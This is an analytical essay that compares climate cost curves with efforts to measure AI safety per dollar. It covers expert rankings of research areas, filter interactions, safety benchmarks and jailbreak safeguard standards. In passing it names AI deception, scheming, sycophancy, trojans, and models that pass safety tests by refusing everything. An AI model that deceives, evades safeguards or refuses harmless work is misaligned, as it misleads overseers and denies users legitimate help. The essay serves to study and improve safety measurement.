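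Taylor proposes a Pareto ranking instead. One measure beats another only if it is better on savings or emissions and at least as good on the other. All the measures that nothing beats share first place. The analyst then removes them and repeats the process for the next place. By this method, a 2007 McKinsey curve for Britain was wrong to rank improvements to building structure ahead of better lighting, because Taylor estimates that lighting saved more money (about €62 per megawatt-hour, compared with €51) and avoided more emissions.

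Another method is to assign a price to each tonne and add its value to the savings. At $50 per tonne, the measures in the first example would be worth $600 and $150, which puts them in the right order. Taylor rejects this method because people would dispute the price, but anyone who has to choose between money and emissions needs a price, even if only an implicit one.

The error is smaller in practice than in principle. When Taylor reranked ten money-saving measures from his earlier study, only three changed position, because most of the ten saved electricity and so avoided the same emissions per unit of energy. The order also matters only when a government lacks the staff or funds to carry out every measure that saves money.

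### Slow measures and falling costs

A curve for a single year also does not show how long each measure takes to carry out. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte illustrate the consequences with two invented measures in a world that emits 5 billion tonnes a year.

| | "Cheap" measure | "Deep" measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per tonne | $30 | $60 |
| Greatest possible cut, billion tonnes a year | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Fastest growth of the cut, billion tonnes a year | 0.06 | 0.05 |
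| Time to reach the greatest possible cut | 25 years | 70 years |

To cut emissions by 75 percent by 2050, the world has to avoid 3.75 billion tonnes a year. The cheap measure can avoid only 1.5 billion, so the deep measure has to avoid the other 2.25 billion. The deep measure takes 45 years to reach that level, so work on it has to begin in 2006, while the cheap measure can wait until 2026.

Suppose the government also has an interim target of 0.75 billion tonnes for 2020. If it plans only for 2020, it can meet that target for $28 billion with cheaper options. Preparing for 2050 as well raises the cost of the same cut to $112 billion. But if the government starts the deep measure only in 2021, the two measures together can avoid at most 3 billion tonnes a year by 2050, which is too little to meet the later target.

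The expensive measure comes first in this model only because the target applies to emissions in particular years. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte also tested a limit on total emissions over the whole period, which is a better guide to warming. In that case the expensive measure never started before the cheap one, but under strict limits it still had to start before the cheap one was used up. The model's growth speeds are also invented, so the safer conclusion is that a planner needs to know how quickly each measure can grow, as well as its cost and size.

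What people buy today can also change later costs. Gillingham and Stock distinguish a project's static cost, which covers only that project, from its dynamic cost, which includes its effect on later projects. Past subsidies for solar panels cost $140 to $2,100 per ton avoided. In 2018, Gillingham and Stock estimated that replacing coal power with a large new solar plant would cost $28 per ton. If the subsidies caused even part of that fall, their dynamic cost was much lower than their static cost, but it is hard to tell from the solar record how much of the fall they caused.

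I4CE's *Proper use of the abatement cost to steer the transition* argues that McKinsey's 2007 curves in effect recommended avoiding solar and wind power. This is unfair on wind, which McKinsey priced at around €20 per tonne, well within its €40 limit. McKinsey also advised governments to give long-term incentives for clean technologies. But the curve itself did not show how much early purchases would lower later costs, so anyone who looked only at the chart would have missed the main reason to subsidize solar panels.

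### What a crude ranking can still show

These faults matter most for measures that are close together on the curve. A gap of €10 per tonne means little when new energy prices can move the average by that much. But the policies Gillingham and Stock reviewed cost from less than $10 to more than $1,000 per ton, and governments had adopted or seriously considered all of them. Reforestation cost $1 to $10 per ton, while subsidies for battery electric cars cost $350 to $640. Dynamic effects might justify the car subsidies, but a gap that large at least needs an explanation.

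A rough curve can also draw attention to neglected areas. McKinsey found that power plants and factories, the usual focus of debate, accounted for less than half of the cuts available at up to €40 per tonne, while forestry accounted for a quarter. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte criticize the curves but credit them with showing policymakers why energy efficiency matters. *What counts as climate mitigation costs* also defends McKinsey and the climate panel for pointing to a large potential for cost-effective cuts, though it accepts that institutional barriers are real.

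### Expert rankings of AI safety research

Nobody has published an abatement curve for AI safety, but researchers have asked experts to rank possible work. The most detailed attempt is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It divides technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. Of the 515 researchers invited to rate the areas they knew well, 53 took part.

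Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score. The table adds a Pareto ranking of the top five areas, calculated by Taylor's method.

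| Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise | Pareto rank among these five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | 1= |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 | 1= |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 | 3 |
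| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | 4= |
| Tests of cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 | 4= |

Multiplying the ratings has no strong justification. An area rated 5 and 2.5 would beat one rated 3.5 on both questions, by 12.5 to 12.25. If the scale ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the order would reverse, with scores of 6 and 6.25. But the Pareto ranking of the top five is nearly the same, so the choice of formula made little difference there.

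The small number of ratings is a bigger problem. Respondents made 546 assessments, an average of about five per area, but four of the top five areas had only three or four ratings on each question. Only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, the area would have scored 19.83 and ranked third. O'Brien and colleagues excluded areas with two or fewer ratings on either question and describe the results as directional.

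Respondents may also have favored their own fields. The researchers recruited mainly people who had written key publications in each area, then let them choose what to rate. These people understand the work, but they also have reasons to think it important and worth funding. All but one respondent rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues see this as a strong signal for funders, though specialists in almost any field would probably give similar ratings.

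The security company Irregular and the research organization RAND later ranked priorities in AI security with help from more than 20 experts. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* describes separate top-ten lists for importance and cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective priorities were basic tools that the field lacks, such as shared resources, assessment protocols and procedures for responding to incidents. The most important ones tended to need government action, large partnerships or difficult technical research. A funder with a small budget and a government can choose different priorities more easily from two lists than from a single score.

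Other lists of priorities lack such a ranking. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), scientists from several parts of the world identified research needs but, as O'Brien and colleagues note, did not rank them. Funders are looking for guidance too. The US National Science Foundation requested an expert meeting on AI security in April 2026, and the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* reports that the discussion will inform a paper on research priorities and gaps.

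### Interactions between AI safety measures

Developers usually combine several safeguards, so the value of each depends on the others. Suppose a model faces 1,000 attacks. A filter would stop 90 percent of them, and an $800,000 staff review of suspicious accounts would stop 80 percent. On its own, the review would stop 800 attacks at $1,000 each. If the filter is already in place and the two safeguards fail independently, only 100 attacks reach the reviewers, who stop 80 at $10,000 each.

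However, safeguards may not fail independently. With the same individual success rates, the reviewers could stop anywhere from none to all of the 100 attacks that get past the filter, depending on how many of those attacks also fool the reviewers. Anthropic's activation probe and separate classifier worked well together partly because they tended to make different mistakes. A developer would therefore have to test combinations of safeguards, and even five safeguards that can each be on or off have 32 combinations.

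Some measures have almost no value on their own. Six of the ten most promising areas in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues concern better tests for dangerous abilities. A test can show that a model would help someone make a weapon, but the risk falls only if the developer then adds a safeguard or delays the release. A developer without good tests, in turn, may not know which safeguards it needs. Respondents scored each area separately, so the scores don't show how valuable a test is with or without a response.

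Areas of research also compete for people. The survey asked what $10 million would achieve in each area, but O'Brien and colleagues say the field is short of skilled researchers. If a funder gave $10 million to each of ten areas at once, projects in different areas might try to hire the same people, and total progress would be smaller than the separate ratings suggest.

### Research that takes years

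The two-year limit in the survey creates the problem that Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte described. Respondents rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Some were in security engineering, such as protecting the supply chain for AI hardware and software, and others involved understanding a model's internal reasoning or extracting information it has learned. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definition disadvantages slow research, and they recommend larger programs lasting two to five years for the security work. A funder who used only the promise scores might never start those programs.

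But the climate model assumes a known deadline, so the planner can count back 45 years from it. Nobody knows when AI systems will become dangerous enough to need a particular safeguard. If a research program takes five years and the safeguard is needed in three, the program may be too late to prevent the harm, while work that produces results in one year would have helped. The case for starting slow research early is strong only if the research has a reasonable chance of finishing in time.

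Expert ratings also leave out the dynamic costs that Gillingham and Stock describe. Developing a usable activation probe took research, but later filters could run on a small fraction of the computing power. An area's tractability rating covers progress on its own problems within two years and does not separately count whether it makes other safety work cheaper.

### The missing width of the blocks

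AI safety measures have no common unit of risk reduction equivalent to the tonne of emissions, so an analyst cannot tell how wide to draw each measure's block. The survey's importance rating is a poor substitute because it measures how strongly people agree that a reduction in risk would be significant, not how large it would be. A respondent could strongly agree about both an area that would halve the risk and one that would cut it by a tenth. Without widths, a funder can decide what to fund first but cannot tell how many areas to fund. McKinsey could compare 26.7 billion tonnes of possible cuts with a target of 26 billion, but no one can add up promise scores to see whether the top ten areas would be enough.

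Estimates of the risk that remains after safety work come closer to what such a comparison needs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports expert judgments on 24 risks. According to MIT Sloan, the study used the Delphi method, which gathers judgments over several rounds to find where experts agree. The experts expected practical safety measures to make harm less severe, but even with those measures they put the chance of catastrophic harm above 5 percent for every risk and above 10 percent for five, including weapons and cyberattacks. These figures suggest that the measures the experts had in mind would not be enough. But the study ranked risks and considered the measures as a package, so it cannot show how much any one measure contributed to the reduction or what that contribution would cost.

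## Attempts to measure AI safety per dollar

Analysts can divide a power plant's costs by the kilowatt-hours it generates, or a climate program's costs by the tonnes of emissions it avoids. Researchers and funders have tried or considered several units for AI safety, including the probability of a catastrophe, years of research, benchmark scores and accident rates. Some of these describe the harm itself but are nearly impossible to observe, while others are easy to count but may have little to do with the harm.

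### The probability of a catastrophe

The most direct measure of safety work is how much it reduces the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. People who discuss these risks on internet forums often measure this reduction in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) or in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. In principle, a funder could measure any kind of safety work in microdooms, from filters to treaties. Two funders could also agree on how many microdooms a project would prevent while disagreeing about how much future generations matter.

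One typical forum calculation starts with n, the number of people working on AI safety, and N, an ideal number. It assumes that the ideal workforce would lower the risk by an amount A, with each extra person contributing less than the one before, along a logarithmic curve. One more person then lowers the risk by about:

reduction = A / (n × ln N)

With 350 workers, an ideal workforce of 100,000 and A at 20 percentage points, one more worker averts 0.20 / (350 × 11.5), or about 50 microdooms. If supporting that worker for a whole career costs $2 million, each $1 million averts about 25 microdooms.

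The answer depends on A, which nobody has measured. Safety work can lower the risk by 20 points only if the risk starts at 20 percent or more. Someone who puts it at 1 percent can't set A above 1 point, so the same $1 million buys at most 1.25 microdooms. Estimates of the risk differ at least this much. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, but uses 1 percent as its baseline. A could even be negative, meaning that safety research raises the risk, if the research makes AI easier to sell and so speeds up its development.

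Yet almost any of these inputs makes the spending look worthwhile. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so a microdoom is worth about $3.4 billion to the 340 million Americans now alive. Even at 1.25 microdooms per $1 million spent, the benefits would exceed $4 billion. It's impossible to tell from this calculation whether safety work is extraordinarily underfunded or the formula is too generous.

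Jones is more cautious about what money can achieve. His model can be written as:

remaining risk = (1 − φ)δ + φδ(1 − ξ)^D

Here δ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, D is total spending measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, δ is 1 percent and both φ and ξ are one half. Jones calculates that the optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If δ is only 0.5 percent, optimal spending falls to 8.3 percent of GDP. In 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of them it was zero.

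These shares look too high by the model's own figures. Jones estimates that removing all the removable risk is worth about 60 percent of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years adds up to 158 percent. The calculation appears to compare the benefit of ten years of protection with the cost of one year's spending. If it counted all ten years of spending, the first dollar in the baseline case would return about 42 cents, and the best policy would be to spend nothing. Spending would become worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the best policy would be to spend about 8 percent of GDP a year.

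Jones chose a plausible value for ξ rather than estimating it from data. At his baseline, spending the first year's worth of U.S. GDP, about $29 trillion, averts 2,500 microdooms at roughly $12 billion each. In the forum example, averting a microdoom costs $40,000. Jones considers far larger sums, but that explains little of the gap, because even the first dollars in his model avert microdooms at about $8 billion each. Estimates that differ by a factor of more than 100,000 can't show whether safety got 20 percent cheaper last year.

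### Quality-adjusted years of research

Measuring safety work by the amount of research it produces avoids having to estimate the probability of extinction. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, evaluates events and competitions meant to draw researchers into the field. The center measured their benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of work, starting now, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field at peak productivity. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how models withstand inputs designed to fool them.

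The center converts other kinds of work into QARYs by multiplying weights for the researcher's role, ability, topic and productivity, for the delay before the work happens, and for the chance that the researcher stays in AI. It adds up the results over each career, then subtracts what the same people would have produced without the program. In its simplest example, a $100,000 program reaches 100 researchers and gives each a 1 percent chance of switching to adversarial robustness for 60 years. The benefit is 100 × 0.01 × 60 = 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

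The real programs took place at major machine learning conferences. One was a competition to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviors that someone planted in a model. The center compared these programs with paying a talented researcher to work on trojans.

| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
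| Trojan detection competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The center credits one scientist with 84 QARYs in one year because it assumes that this person is ten times as able as average and that trojans are ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. The social event scores so well because it cost about $15 per participant and many participants were professors, each of whom counts as ten scientists. The center assumed that attending would shift participants' later research very slightly toward safety, but did not check whether this happened. It recommends that future evaluations compare participants' research records with those of a control group.

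The ranking also doesn't show where to put a large budget, since a social event can't usefully absorb $1 million. The Center for AI Safety says the models should support decisions rather than determine them, and describes most of the inputs as first-pass guesses. The most important input is relevance. The center estimates that a program's impact could differ more than a thousandfold between two plausible views about which topics matter. The top and bottom rows of the table differ by a factor of about 830, so a funder who disagreed about the relevance of a single topic could reverse the order.

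A QARY is also a poor unit for a learning curve because it measures effort instead of results. If better methods let a scientist produce twice as much safety in a year, the number of QARYs would stay the same unless someone revised the weights. Measuring solar power in engineers' working years would hide progress in the same way.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Running one is cheap, and anyone can repeat it on a new model, so a developer could easily calculate the cost per point gained. But a higher score on a safety benchmark may only mean that the model has become more capable.

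In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. They collected several dozen language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then statistically combined them into the single capability score that best summarized the differences between models. This score captured about 70 percent of the variation. They ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. In the table, a positive number means that more capable models looked safer.

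| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| TAP | Resists jailbreaks written by another model | −43% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
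| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress in safety.

The choice of scoring formula alone can determine how closely a measure of calibration tracks accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it assigns 70 percent confidence to its answers. In language models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1 percent for the root mean square calibration error. The Brier score combines calibration with a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right.

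A safety benchmark that tracks capability would produce a misleading learning curve. As computing got cheaper and models improved, the cost of each extra point on TruthfulQA, for example, would fall even if developers spent nothing on safety. The improvement might still be real, since a model with fewer misconceptions is more reliable, but the lower cost per point would mostly reflect the falling price of capability.

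Choosing only benchmarks with a low correlation doesn't solve the problem, because those benchmarks may measure different things. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared the rankings from nine benchmarks that had passed Ren and colleagues' test. Many of the correlations between the rankings were very low, and only the three jailbreak benchmarks clearly agreed with each other.

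Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks meant to measure refusal often had correlations near or below zero with one another, as did those meant to measure bias. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did.

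Developers often report only one bias score, accuracy on the BBQ benchmark. In a typical BBQ question, a man and a woman go to the gym, and the model must identify who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. They caution that weak agreement between benchmarks does not prove that the benchmarks are badly made, since a word like "bias" can cover several properties.

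Benchmarks for AI agents have similar faults. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of agents' behavior as safe or unsafe. Its main score averages the share of unsafe records a model catches and the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct, giving more weight to the lower one. Always answering "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, although those five could somewhat distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. Small samples of models can also mislead. Among seven models, those that did better on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests (a correlation of −0.64), but the relationship disappeared among 18 models.

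Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) review 373 studies of evaluation and safety in *EvalSafetyGap*, and cite an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks no longer separated the leading models well. They found no common safety protocol that developers apply consistently across leading models, and they advise against combining the evidence into a single score.

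### What counts as safety spending

The same confusion makes safety spending hard to count. Training a model on people's preferences can make it both safer and a better product, so an accountant could count all, part or none of the cost as safety spending. Ren and colleagues argue that whether work is labeled safety research often depends on who did it. Research from a safety team gets the label by default, companies have public relations reasons to use it, and researchers use it to appeal to funders.

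Headcounts give a rough, low estimate of spending on AI safety. One forum count from September 2025 found about 600 technical and 500 other full-time AI safety workers at 113 organizations. Assuming each costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, the total is about $330 million. This excludes computing for filters and safety experiments, and payments to people who rate models' answers. Including these could make the total several times larger, though the amount of safety work would be the same. Even so, spending 1 percent of American GDP, which Jones considers justified in most of his scenarios, would be almost 900 times the staff estimate.

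Measuring the cost per unit of safety requires a fixed list of expenses as well as a fixed unit. If a company starts counting its preference training as safety work, its safety spending will appear to jump and its safety per dollar will appear to drop sharply.

### Incident rates and modeled accidents

Airlines and factories often measure safety by counting accidents. An AI company could count harmful incidents per million conversations, which could work well for common harms such as leaked personal data. The rate would depend on how many incidents people notice and report, so better monitoring could make a system look more dangerous. The total also matters. If incidents rise from 100 to 150 while use triples, the rate halves but more people come to harm.

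Counting catastrophes is a poor way to measure their risk because there are too few of them. After five years without an AI catastrophe, the rule of three, which FAR.AI used for jailbreaks, gives an upper limit on the risk of three in five, or 60 percent a year. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take 300 years without a catastrophe, under unchanged conditions.

Nuclear engineers also have few accidents to count, so they calculate how often to expect one. Core damage frequency is the expected number of times per year that a reactor's fuel overheats badly enough to be damaged. Engineers list the sequences of failures that could cause this and multiply the probabilities. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its generators fail to start one time in 100, and its last backup fails one time in 50. That sequence has a frequency of 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 per year, or once in 100,000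 years. Dividing the cost of another generator by the drop in frequency gives the cost per unit of risk reduction.

The same method for AI misuse might use this equation:

catastrophes per year = serious attempts × share that get past the safeguards × share that then succeed because of the model's help

If there are 20 attempts a year to cause a catastrophe, 10 percent get past the safeguards, and 2 percent of those succeed, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.04 a year. A $10 million filter that halves the share getting past the safeguards would prevent 0.02 catastrophes a year, at a cost of $500 million per catastrophe prevented. With two attempts a year instead of 20, that cost would be $5 billion.

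This approach is more informative than a single guess about extinction because people can see which number they disagree about, and red teams can test one of the numbers. Jones's model skips these steps and relates spending directly to risk. But generators and pumps have long failure records, while nobody has a comparable record of serious attempts to cause a catastrophe with AI. An attacker, unlike a faulty generator, also searches for the weakest part of the system, and the resources needed for that search affect how many attempts succeed.

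A calculated frequency also leaves out any kind of failure that the analysts didn't think of. Canale illustrates this with a deliberately simple simulation in which developers fix every failure they detect but never detect one category. The system looks perfect by its own tests, and an audit reveals only part of the gap:

audited alignment = C / (C + pU)

C is the number of failures corrected, U is the number still undetected, and p is the chance that the audit finds each undetected failure. If 80 failures are corrected, 20 are undetected and p is one half, the share corrected is 100 percent according to the developer's tests and 89 percent according to the audit, but the true share is 80 percent. If the developer then pays for a better audit, the measured share will fall although the system hasn't changed.

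### A hazard that grows with capability

Even a complete count of failures would not be comparable across models, because a more capable model can do more damage when a safeguard fails. Ren and colleagues found this trend in tests of weapons knowledge, where safety scores in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity had correlations of −81 to −88 percent with general capability. They describe safety as a set of requirements that changes over time, as greater capability solves some problems and creates or worsens others.

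Suppose that a model could cause 100 units of expected harm a year without safeguards, and that a $10 million filter prevents 90 percent of it. The next model could cause 1,000 units, and the same filter prevents 90 percent of that at the same price.

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without the filter | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harm prevented | 90 | 900 |
| Cost per unit prevented | $111,000 | $11,000 |
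| Harm remaining | 10 | 100 |

Safety has become ten times cheaper per unit of harm prevented, but the share of harm stopped hasn't changed. The later model is ten times as dangerous when measured by the harm that remains, and the developer would have to stop 99 percent of the harm to return to the earlier level. Rubin and colleagues could hold sulfur dioxide removal at 90 percent and learn something useful from the falling cost because a tonne of sulfur dioxide doesn't become more harmful when a utility builds a better power plant.

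Holding the remaining harm constant is the most sensible choice for someone who cares about the danger to the public. It is also the hardest to apply, because it requires estimating how much harm each new model could do without safeguards, which developers can't observe directly.

### Separate units for separate risks

Some researchers would reply that AI safety does not need a single unit of measurement. When scrubbers spread, regulators measured sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides separately because they had no unit for clean air, and each pollution control had its own learning rate. Canale likewise sets a separate target for each risk.

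The best argument for this view is that averages can hide large changes. Canale cites a study of one family of models that process images. A fault called language shortcuts fell from 27.5 percent in the version with 7 billion parameters to 4.7 percent in the version with 72 billion, while visual sycophancy rose from 72.4 to 95.3 percent. The average of the two stayed at 50 percent. Similarly, Desai and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones.

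Some narrow units also appear consistent enough to use. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models between AgentHarm and a separate test that used jailbreak prompts. Both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. The three jailbreak benchmarks in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* also agree, but this is weaker evidence because all three attacks used the same collection of harmful requests, and Desai and colleagues show that shared design alone can produce agreement.

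Narrow units are probably enough for a developer who wants to know whether its filter against biological misuse is getting cheaper. A funder can't use them to decide whether the next $1 million should go to that filter or to research on deception, because there is no way to convert between the two. Relying on narrow units also favors risks that already have tests. Ren and colleagues had to leave out trojans and several other areas because they lacked well-established benchmarks.

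Even when safety is split into separate risks, the hazard within each one can still grow. A target of stopping 90 percent of attacks on a biology filter would have to become stricter as the protected model learned more biology. Someone would still have to judge how much stricter, but that judgment would concern only one kind of harm, and specialists in biological weapons are better placed to make it than anyone is to estimate the total risk from AI.

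## What policy can do with and without a cost curve

Energy planners used the solar learning curve to estimate the cost of making solar power competitive, and could measure what they were paying for in watts or kilowatt-hours. AI safety has no agreed unit of output, so governments cannot copy most of the policies used for solar power. They can still set minimum standards, require common tests and reward developers whose safeguards pass them.

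### The cost of reaching break-even

If experience lowers costs, someone has to buy a new technology while it is still expensive. The learning investment is the extra money buyers spend in that period, compared with the price of the established rival:

learning investment = sum of (new price − rival's price) over all units sold before the prices match

Suppose manufacturers have made 1,000 units of a clean product that now costs $200, its rival costs $100 and the learning rate is 20 percent. The price falls to $160 after one doubling of cumulative production, $128 after two and $102 after three, and it reaches $100 at about 8,600 units. Until then, buyers pay a total of about $214,000 more than the rival would have cost, and this extra spending is the learning investment. Later units cost less than the rival, and by about 22,000 units those savings have repaid the investment, ignoring interest.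 At a learning rate of 10 percent, the product doesn't match the rival's price until about 96,000 units, and the learning investment is about $1.6 million, more than seven times as much.

According to the IEA's *Experience Curves for Energy Technology Policy* (2000), solar modules could compete with fossil fuel plants once they cost $0.50 per watt. At a learning rate of 20 percent, reaching that price would take about 200 gigawatts of cumulative production and another $60 billion of learning investment. Buyers had spent only $3 billion to $4 billion by 1998. The data were also consistent with learning rates of 22 percent, which would lower the remaining investment to $40 billion, and 18 percent, which would raise it to $120 billion.

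The curve alone could not predict when modules would break even, because that depended on how fast sales grew. The IEA expected them to break even around 2025 if sales kept growing by 15 percent a year, and around 2015 if sales grew by 30 percent. By 2019, modules cost $0.38 per watt, below the target. The calculation assumes that sales cause the whole fall in price. If part of the fall comes from other industries, as it did for solar modules, a subsidy speeds up less of it than planners expect.

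### Tariffs, auctions and targets

A feed-in tariff guarantees the owner of a new plant a fixed price for its electricity. Germany's 2000 law paid solar plants about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years. From 2002 the rate for new plants fell by 5 percent a year, while existing plants kept their original rate. Setting such a schedule requires forecasting costs. If costs fell by 20 percent with each doubling of production and production doubled every two years, costs would drop by 67 percent in ten years but the tariff by only 40 percent, leaving plant owners with large profits at the expense of other electricity users. Germany later tied the cuts to how much solar power people installed, so that a rush to build would lower the tariff faster.

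In an auction, companies bid the price at which they would supply electricity, and the government accepts the lowest bids. The government doesn't need to forecast costs because the bids reveal how cheaply companies think they can build. The average winning price in Germany's auctions for large solar plants fell from about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2015 to less than 5 cents in 2018.

A government can also set a cost target. The US Department of Energy started its SunShot program in 2011 to cut the cost of large solar plants to about $1 per watt, or 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, by 2020. The department announced in 2017 that these plants had reached the target. Module prices were falling worldwide, so reaching the target does not show how much the program contributed. Researchers can check whether a target is realistic by comparing it with a learning curve, as Nemet did for a price of $1.00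 per watt in *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model*.

Policy can also bring break-even sooner by making the competing technology more expensive. After Sweden taxed carbon in its heating sector, biofuels' market share in district heating rose by 70 percent and coal's fell by half, according to the IEA.

| Policy | What the government has to measure | Does it need a learning rate? |
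|---|---|---|
| Learning investment | Output, cumulative production and the rival's price | Yes |
| Feed-in tariff | Electricity delivered | Only to schedule cuts in advance |
| Auction | Electricity delivered | No |
| Cost target | Cost per watt or kilowatt-hour | No, though it helps in choosing the target |
| Carbon tax | Tonnes emitted | No |
| Equipment requirement | Whether the equipment is there and works | No |

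Only the equipment requirement works without a unit of output or harm.

### Why a filter never breaks even

Even with a perfect unit of safety, a learning investment, which subsidizes a technology until it breaks even with the alternative, would not suit a filter against misuse. The alternative is to run the model without a filter, which costs nothing extra. A filter can become very cheap, but its price can't fall below zero, so the subsidy would never end. Scrubbers had the same problem, and utilities installed them because the law required it.

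Governments can instead make it more expensive to go without a safeguard, as the United States did when it restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, the Department of Commerce imposed export controls and withdrew them after 18 days, once Anthropic had fixed the problem and the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had reviewed the safeguards. This did not require calculating a price per unit of safety. But other developers could learn little about what the government would require of them, because the fix concerned a single technique.

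### A minimum standard built from existing defenses

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published with their July 2026 tests, is a more general requirement. A model meets it if no known or easily found jailbreak of the kinds they collected can reliably make it give practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

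The standard is limited to protection that developers can achieve with publicly described methods already in commercial use. Timm and colleagues recommend using activation probes, monitoring a model's reasoning before it answers, and adding separate filters for prompts and responses. The filters should detect encoded text and cover the whole conversation, because a user can spread a harmful request over several messages. The researchers also recommend training models to put the developer's safety instructions ahead of anything a user writes.

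A regulator that adopted this standard would not have to forecast costs or measure how much harm a filter prevents. It would also know that compliance was possible, which California did not know when it required zero-emission cars in 1990. Because the standard lists attacks to withstand instead of equipment to install, developers could switch to better methods. The IEA warns that support for one technology can shut out others, which then never get the sales they need to improve.

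The standard leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and Timm and colleagues say that meeting it does not guarantee security. Their automated graders also missed 23.6 percent of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample, so some models may look safer than they are. Every request in the test is harmful, so a model that refused everything would pass. A developer also gains nothing from exceeding the minimum. A regulator would therefore need to limit refusals of harmless requests and raise the minimum regularly.

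### Common tests and the weight of a false refusal

Several groups are working on tests that would allow such comparisons. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks, along with false refusals and how easily people can bypass the safeguards. Developers would report separately on each major version of a service, because the same model may have different filters on different platforms. Requirements would become stricter as models became more useful for biological weapons, and vetted scientists could get wider access. GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine the results to show whether the protection is adequate against a given kind of attacker.

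Testers also need to agree on what a result shows. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), a project on comparing biological tests across organizations and countries, distinguishes tests of a model, a complete system, its safeguards and how much AI improves people's performance. A model that knows a lot of virology may be safe to offer with a good filter, so a test of knowledge cannot replace a test of safeguards.

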